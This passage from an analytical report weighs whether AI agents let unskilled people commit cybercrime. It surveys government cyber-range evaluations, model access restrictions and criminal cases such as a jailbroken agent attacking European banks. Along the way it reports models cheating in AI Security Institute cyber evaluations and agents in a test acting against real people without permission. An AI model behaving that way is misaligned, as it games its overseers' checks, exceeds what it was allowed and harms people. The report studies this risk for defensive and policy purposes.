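More importantly, no novices took part in the second study, so while it is strong evidence that agents can do this technical work, it is weaker evidence that novices can get them to do it. The researchers giving the instructions knew that every challenge had a solution and could tell when a process had frozen. One model also built on progress another model had made on the same target, which saved time and money, so some of RAND's figures may be lower than they would have been from a clean start.

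### How quickly agents are improving

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks become 2.8 times as long at the slower rate and 5.9 times as long at the faster one. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that two models it had tested that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend predicted.

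By then the tasks were too easy to measure the best models properly. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text a model could process on each task. Without that limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a length. AISI had also timed human experts on only just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

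A second group, the research firm Lyptus, got a similar result. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus tested models with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found that the models' offensive cyber capabilities had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019.

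Short tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan an attack and carry out many steps in order. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. A later version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed AISI's other range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

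Spending more on computing also helps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the researchers multiplied a model's computing budget by the same factor, the model got further through an attack by about the same amount, and they saw no plateau. A novice who can't give an agent better advice may therefore be able to compensate by paying for more computing.

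Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* on tests where models had to find unpublished weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for its newer GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. The older model did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are a loose guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

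### Zero Energy

The newest result comes from Zero Energy, a range that AISI built to be much harder. It has stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no route deliberately left through the network for models to find. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
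| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

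The models went beyond applying known methods by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They also worked from only a high-level goal, without human help, as the news site Thesis9 explains in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This is relevant to whether novices can direct an agent, as well as to what the agent can do, because a novice can state a goal as easily as an expert.

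### Test networks and defended networks

Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection in a real company or stay inside for long. The range was smaller than most corporate networks and had no real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. A configuration mistake gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. Although they had no login details, they in effect started with a foothold.

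AISI's earlier ranges were even easier, because they had few defensive tools and didn't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so completing a task doesn't always prove that a model has the skill the task was meant to test.

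Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include human defenders, who may be using AI themselves. Such tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they used basic means, such as exposed login details. These cases show that agents can get into carelessly protected systems outside a laboratory, but they are weak evidence of how agents would do against a bank.

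Evidence from actual attacks supports the same conclusion. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used agent software that other people had designed for authorised security testing. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The agents were faster and more thorough than human attackers who lacked these tools, and they were cheap to run in large numbers. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect.

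Noise is a bigger problem for attackers who have a specific target. If an agent tries 1,000 small companies and 970 of them notice and block it, it still gets into 30. That is a good result for a criminal who doesn't care which companies they are, but someone who wants to rob one particular bank will probably fail.

The rise in AI-assisted attacks isn't direct evidence about novices. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed hackers use the most prominent of these tools, and some of the rise may come from existing attackers changing their methods. Only three weeks earlier, British officials had not yet seen exploitation increase to match the surge in newly discovered weaknesses, as Martin reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

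### Can novices direct an agent?

RAND's researchers needed to tell the agent very little, but they gave it a known target and a clear definition of success. Agents have done worse when they had to decide where to look. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents using models from 2025 solved nine of ten challenges, each with a hidden marker that proved success. Irregular points out that real targets have no such markers, so an agent attacking one would probably report more worthless findings.

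The agents did worse when the researchers gave them a broad area to search and let them choose their own targets. SC Media describes one case in which an agent took about 500 actions over an hour and found nothing, while a human analyst got full access in about five minutes. The researchers concluded that a person should choose the direction and let the AI carry out the work. The penetration testing trial by Yu and colleagues supports this, since the agent reached no internal systems when it worked alone.

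Those agents were weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which needed no such help on Zero Energy. Agents need less and less direction, but a novice using an older or cheaper model may still have to notice when it is stuck, which takes some judgement.

Novices may also struggle to keep an agent under control. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If specialists can lose control of an agent in a test they designed, a teenager is unlikely to notice when one does something that could lead the police to him. Such a mistake might not prevent the attack, but it would make a second one less likely.

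Directing an attack also includes choosing a worthwhile victim. An agent can suggest companies and look up their finances, so a novice could delegate much of this too. He would still have to judge the suggestions, and the tests don't measure how well novices do that because the researchers chose the target or the area to search.

### Can novices obtain one?

AI companies restrict access to the models that are best at hacking. Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview. In August 2026, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, days after it delayed Astra because of the hacking abilities that model had shown in safety tests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

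OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, with tighter safeguards on higher-risk requests. Thesis9 notes that only approved security users can access a version with fewer refusals, and that OpenAI continues to monitor them. AISI tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so the public version that a novice can sign up for is more restricted than the one that solved Zero Energy.

These restrictions protect less against the level of ability RAND tested, because its researchers used models already on general sale. The NCSC also found attackers buying access from illegal resellers, which weakens any control that depends on knowing who the customer is. Some sellers on the forums were offering access to Claude that they didn't have, so a novice who tries to buy access this way may lose his money.

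Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, are harder to control. Their developers can't ban a user, monitor a private copy or withdraw a model after release, and users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

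The strongest downloadable model in those tests was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On short tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, one of the two models RAND used. So by that summer a novice could probably have downloaded a model close in ability to those that solved RAND's challenges. GLM-5.2 was further behind on longer attacks. In The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32, then stalled. According to AISI, a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 found that Kimi K3, another downloadable model, also trailed the leading American closed models on hacking.

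Price is unlikely to put many people off. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker downloadable model. But those prices are for using the models on the developers' computers, where the developers could monitor that use. Running a private copy avoids that monitoring but needs powerful hardware, a requirement forum members were already complaining about in 2025.

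If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a downloadable model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would appear between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether downloadable models will match the large jumps that began with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those models might take longer to catch up, or the gap might keep shrinking.

| Model | What it could do | Who could use it |
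| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | Solved RAND's challenges | The public, with guardrails |
| GLM-5.2 | Matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and stalled partway through The Last Ones | Anyone with the hardware or a hosting service |
| Mythos Preview | Completed both of AISI's earlier ranges in some attempts | Users chosen by Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, safeguards off | Solved Zero Energy every time | Testers (approved security users get a monitored version with fewer refusals) |

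As of December 2026, the premises about ability and access are therefore both true for weakly defended targets. For better-defended targets, no single model has yet satisfied both. That gap depends on AI companies' guardrails and a lead of a few months, neither of which has much to do with how novices learn.

### What delegation leaves to the offender

Some harmful crimes are complete once the technical work is done. If an AI agent can break into a network for a former employee who wants to destroy the company's files, the only other thing he needs is a willingness to risk arrest.

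A crime meant to make money can do most of its damage even if the criminal is never paid. In the SaferAI ransomware scenario, failure to collect a ransom limits the harm mainly because it leads attackers to give up. The baseline assumes that each gang makes 200 attempts a year, so if novices each quit after ten unpaid attempts, 20 of them would make as many attempts as one gang makes in a year. Ten attempts take much less effort with an agent, and some novices might let it continue because stopping it would be more trouble than letting it run.

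Cashing out and gaining trust remain difficult for anyone who wants a regular income. An agent can write to a potential money mule, but a real person or account still has to receive the money and take the risk. It can draft a persuasive application to a ransomware group, but it can't give the applicant a record of past crimes or a member to vouch for him. The police also remain a threat, and may find it easier to catch someone who doesn't understand what traces his agent leaves.

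Administrative work, which wore out many booter operators, is better suited to delegation. The NCSC described an AI-assisted attacker as one that "never needs a break and never gets tired of asking". An agent that handled routine maintenance as tirelessly could keep an operator in business long after he would otherwise have quit. Estimates of how many novices AI lets into cybercrime would not include this effect.

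The forum evidence for this is still limited, since Hughes and colleagues saw agents begin to take over maintenance work only in 2026. Agents may take over customer contact next, because chatbots can already answer questions about failed payments in most languages. They could also answer questions from a ransomware gang's victims, although a company deciding whether to pay also has to believe that the gang will keep its word.

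In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. That is plausible for people who already want to attack someone, but it leaves out the much larger number who were mildly curious and left a cybercrime forum after a day. Most of them probably had no crime in mind for an AI agent to carry out. A few might try one if it took a single request, but no study has yet measured how many.

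## Criminal cases in which AI stood in for missing skill

RAND's researchers tested an agent on their security challenges, which didn't involve choosing a victim, getting paid or risking arrest. Criminals who use AI face all three, and some have left enough evidence to show how much the AI helped.

To judge a case, it helps to know what the offender could do before, what AI supplied, whether a purchased tool could have supplied the same thing, and what finally limited the offence. News reports often leave out the offender's earlier ability and the tools already on sale, which together make up the baseline for estimating AI uplift.

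### An extortionist and a ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code helped break into networks, selected which data to take, analysed the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

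This person was probably not a novice. They had given the agent a file describing their preferred methods, though they could have copied it from someone else. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, also described AI as helping skilled attackers. He told The Verge that one sophisticated attacker could now do what might once have taken a team of them, according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

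AI therefore supplied labour more than knowledge. The extortionist could have bought some of that labour, such as access to networks that someone else had broken into, but would have had to find partners, trust them not to take the money, and probably share the ransom. Anthropic banned the accounts, which ended the campaign at least on its own service. Anthropic lists ransom demands but no payments, so the extortionist may have earned nothing.

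The report's ransomware seller looks much more like a novice. The seller, who was based in the UK, advertised ransomware on Dread and other forums from at least January 2025 for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic says the seller appeared unable to write the encryption code or fix problems without Claude. If so, AI let a person with little skill make malware.

But the seller could have bought ransomware instead of making it, and the customers could have bought it from someone else. Ransomware was already the most common malware on dark web markets in the 2010s. AI turned a possible buyer into a maker, which affects the number of victims less than it first appears to. Anthropic mentions no sales and banned this account too.

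It is also hard to judge what someone could do without an AI model from their conversations with it. People often hand over work they could do themselves because that is easier. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who relied heavily on Claude despite knowing a lot about the inner workings of Windows. Anthropic saw the ransomware seller's requests but never saw the seller try to work alone.

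### Hundreds of firewalls with weak passwords

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, gives a more detailed account of a low-skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls, devices that control what enters and leaves a network, in over 55 countries. The attackers had left their plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a public server, so AWS could read their notes on what worked.

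AWS rated their skill as low to medium. They could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, but they struggled when a situation differed from the plan. They got plans and a large collection of custom scripts from at least two commercial AI services. AWS says such a collection would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

The break-ins were simple. The attackers relied on poor passwords rather than software weaknesses in the firewalls, and they used well-known free tools inside the networks. A patient person could probably have done much of this without AI, but perhaps not in 55 countries within six weeks.

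The attackers repeatedly failed against updated systems, according to their notes, and they described one victim's most important machines as "well-protected". They usually moved on to easier targets. AWS thought they might be preparing for ransomware attacks but doesn't describe any. AI seems to have helped much more with easy targets than with hard ones, as in RAND's trial with chatbots. However, the attackers were using models from before the spring of 2026, and they might get further with a newer agent.

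### Young offenders in Japan

Japanese police have arrested several young people who used chatbots. An early example was Ryuki Hayashi, an unemployed 25-year-old who allegedly asked several AI systems for information in March 2023 and combined their answers into a virus. The Yomiuri Shimbun, quoted in *Japan man arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024), called it the first known case of its kind in the country. Police found the virus because they had arrested him over a fraudulently obtained SIM card, according to The Star's *Man in Japan arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024). They then arrested him for making the virus, not for using it.

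VnExpress' *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports that three boys aged 14, 15 and 16 bought stolen identities and passwords online and used ChatGPT to develop a program that signed up for mobile phone contracts in the victims' names. They allegedly sold at least 2,500 contracts for about $50,000.

The boys depended on the criminal market as well as on AI. ChatGPT could help with the program, but somebody else had to steal the passwords. They could perhaps have bought the program too, as the booter operator bought his website's code for $40. They also found buyers, so they had a way to cash out before the police stopped them.

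In a third case, a 17-year-old from Osaka used a program he had created with ChatGPT to take about 7.25 million membership records from a chain of internet cafes, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025). He told investigators that finding weaknesses was fun, and difficulty getting paid would not have stopped someone with that motive.

In 2026 police arrested a 15-year-old over an attack that cancelled more than 46,000 subscriptions to Bandai Channel, an anime streaming service. ChatGPT helped him write the program that sent the cancellations, but The Record's *Japanese teen arrested over cyberattack that disrupted anime streaming service* reports that he found the weakness himself. Automaton's *15-year-old arrested in Japan over alleged cyberattacks on Bandai Namco* adds that he had been teaching himself to code since about the fourth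 grade, so he had roughly five years of practice. He could not have used a ready-made tool, because he had only just discovered the weakness, but he might well have written the program without ChatGPT. Police identified him partly from communication records.

Financial News (2026) describes two South Korean middle-school pupils who broke into a public corporation's server in Seoul, and attributes their ability to teaching themselves. Many self-taught teenagers were already doing similar things before ChatGPT, so it is easy to give it too much credit for what a young hacker does.

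In an Australian case, a chatbot may have come closer to teaching the suspect. Police charged a Sydney man over a breach of court data and say that the chatbot wrote code and gave him "coaching", according to Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026). But criminal investigators rarely test what a suspect can do without the chatbot.

### A Seoul hacker before and after AI agents

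Most cases show only what an offender did with AI. But in October 2026, Seoul police announced a case in which a man had been hacking companies for about a year before he adopted AI agents. The dates come from *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the police statement.

| | Before AI agents | With AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | September 2025 to late August 2026 | 31 August to 13 October 2026 |
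| Organisations breached | About 30 | 60 |
| Average per month | 2.5 | 41 |

The monthly rate rose about 16-fold. The figure of 30 is a total of about 90 minus the 60, and older break-ins may be harder to discover, so the true increase could be smaller. It is also unclear what the man's six alleged accomplices contributed. Still, few other cases come this close to comparing one offender with and without AI.

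The man was not a novice. From 2019 to 2022 he carried out simulated attacks for a security company, and the Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) says he learned hacking there. He told investigators, however, that he had learned from YouTube videos and blogs. He had studied arts and sports and had no formal training in computing.

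One of his AI tools was Artex, a system that runs penetration tests by itself. Artex is a ready-made tool, so it makes little sense to ask whether a ready-made tool could have done the same job. Before using Artex, he had used an ordinary website vulnerability scanner, which found him far fewer victims.

His income may not have grown as fast as his list of victims. The group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, or roughly $7,000 each, a small fraction of what the extortionist described by Anthropic demanded. Police arrested the man within two weeks of the last of the 60 break-ins. Attacking more companies leaves more traces for investigators to follow, though it is unclear whether they found him that way.

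### 1,801 orders to an agent

The best example of AI replacing skill comes from the security company SOCRadar. In *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, published on 20 November 2026, Faisal (2026) reports that a French speaker with almost no technical skill used an agent to attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls over nine days. The man typed 1,801 orders in misspelled French, and the agent wrote the attack programs. In one order, he asked for neatly organized files of bank customers' records.

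That is 200 orders a day, so he had to keep deciding what he wanted next rather than state a goal and wait. The testers in Yu and colleagues' trial similarly had to keep redirecting their agent, but they had experience of breaking into systems, and he seems to have managed with very little.

Spelling mistakes and simple orders are imperfect evidence of low skill, since an expert in a hurry might type the same way. He also may not have got into all 50 of the organisations he attacked. He did end up with 10 gigabytes of stolen data, which he could not have got by renting a booter. He could have obtained similar data by buying access and stolen records, but he would have had to pay for them and risk being cheated.

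He gave himself away by carelessly leaving the stolen data and all of his orders to the agent on an open server. The agent had supplied the skill to break in, but it had not made him any better at hiding.

Similar reports appeared earlier in the year. Ahmed (2026), in *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts*, describes an amateur whose mistakes AI did not hide. In October, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites.

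### Why state hackers reveal little about novices

Anthropic also found a Chinese hacker who used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. The company thinks this was probably an intelligence operation. The hacker appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases, and used Claude for 12 of the 14 attack tactics that MITRE lists.

Those results are more serious than anything the Japanese teenagers did, but they are weaker evidence about novices because the hacker was already an expert in Windows, Linux, websites and databases. AI probably saved time on work the hacker could do without it, and a state that wants the same information can hire more staff if AI is unavailable.

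Not all state-backed workers are skilled, however. Anthropic's report also covers North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign technology companies and earn money for the regime. North Korea used to spend years training such workers. Some of those using Claude apparently couldn't write basic code or a professional e-mail without it, yet they passed interviews and kept their jobs.

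This case may be the report's best evidence that AI can remove a bottleneck. The regime supplied the organisation, and cash-out was fairly easy because the employer paid a salary. The workers mainly lacked the ability to do the job. But the work was mostly ordinary website programming, which is what chatbots do best, so the case doesn't show that the same people could break into a company.

### What a case can prove

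The French speaker's nine days show that an unskilled person can get an agent to steal data, but not how often novices who try this succeed. Twenty such cases would be an alarming success rate if only 25 novices had tried, and a very low one if 200,000 had. The number of attempts is hard to know because police and companies rarely hear about the people who gave up.

Finding ChatGPT on a suspect's computer is weaker evidence each year that AI enabled the crime, because more people use chatbots. If 70% of teenagers who code use one, about 70% of arrested teenage hackers should have used one even if it made no difference to their crimes. Nearly all of them would once have used Google, and nobody would have counted their attacks as Google-enabled. What the suspect could do before using AI is more useful evidence, but it is often the least detailed part of a case.

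### Who gets noticed

AI companies see only their own users, so Anthropic can't watch someone who uses a rival's model or runs one at home. The South Korean security company Genians has found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky experiments with models on its own computers. Anthropic found both the extortionist and the hacker targeting Vietnam through ad hoc searches, so it could easily have missed others like them among its own users. The company also has mixed incentives, because a dramatic case is embarrassing but shows that Anthropic is vigilant and that its product is powerful.

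The offenders who get caught may be the least careful. AWS and SOCRadar learned so much because the attackers left their files in the open. If unskilled people make that mistake more often, published cases will include too many novices relative to experts. Some careful novices may also have gone unnoticed after asking an agent to check their security.

Offenders have reasons to misrepresent their skill. A forum seller gains from seeming like an expert, a defendant may prefer to seem like someone who watched a few videos, and an attacker who is still free can leave false clues. In October 2026 an unknown person used Artex against South Korean financial companies, hitting 16 firms and exposing 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The security company CrowdStrike found a session in which the attacker had asked Claude Code to draft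 a CV for a security researcher. The CV gave an age of 26, but the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make them 19 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). Nobody has verified either age.

President Lee Jae Myung said of these attacks that people could now hack "with ease even without specialized skills" (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). He may be right, but investigators did not know who the attacker was or how skilled they were. There is stronger evidence that some firms had weak defences, since regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 they had reviewed.

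Collections of incidents can leave out the details that matter most. According to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupts Bandai Channel, 46,000 Accounts Affected* (2026), a 15-year-old used ChatGPT to help create a malicious program. The summary omits that he found the weakness himself and had coded for years. A researcher who counted such entries could easily record him as a novice. Most of these accounts are also based on allegations by police or companies, and a trial may change the picture of who did what.

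### What crime statistics would have to show

If AI were letting more people commit cybercrime, some of the increase should eventually appear in crime data, but other changes would also raise those totals.

| What has changed | What the data should show |
| --- | --- |
| More novices are offending | More first-time suspects, and a larger share with no technical background |
| Existing offenders are working faster | More victims per suspect, with little change in the number of suspects |
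| Offenders have become more able | People known for minor attacks begin to break into better-defended targets |
| Police are catching more people | More suspects, with no increase in attacks |

Security companies mostly count attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that hands-on intrusions at financial institutions rose 43% in two years. That could mean more attackers, busier attackers or better detection. Such a count would not distinguish the Seoul group's 60 victims from those of 60 novices with one victim each. Complaints to the FBI about AI-enabled fraud have a similar limitation, because victims usually don't know whether the offender is new to crime.

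Police records are more promising because they concern people. They would need to include when a suspect first offended, the suspect's training or work history, and what the suspect used AI for. An increase in young suspects alone wouldn't be enough, since it could mean that police had started to pay more attention to schools. The records also lag behind the technology. The internet cafe company's first notice about its breach, listed in the AI Incident Database, dates from January 2025, but police did not arrest the 17-year-old until December. Arrests in 2026 may therefore reflect the chatbots of 2025 more than current agents.

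Defacement archives could provide an earlier sign. Extending the Dutch study of these archives to 2026 could show whether more new names appear each year and whether newcomers progress faster than they did before ChatGPT. The study would cover only one minor kind of attack, and existing hackers can pick new names, but it would at least count offenders.
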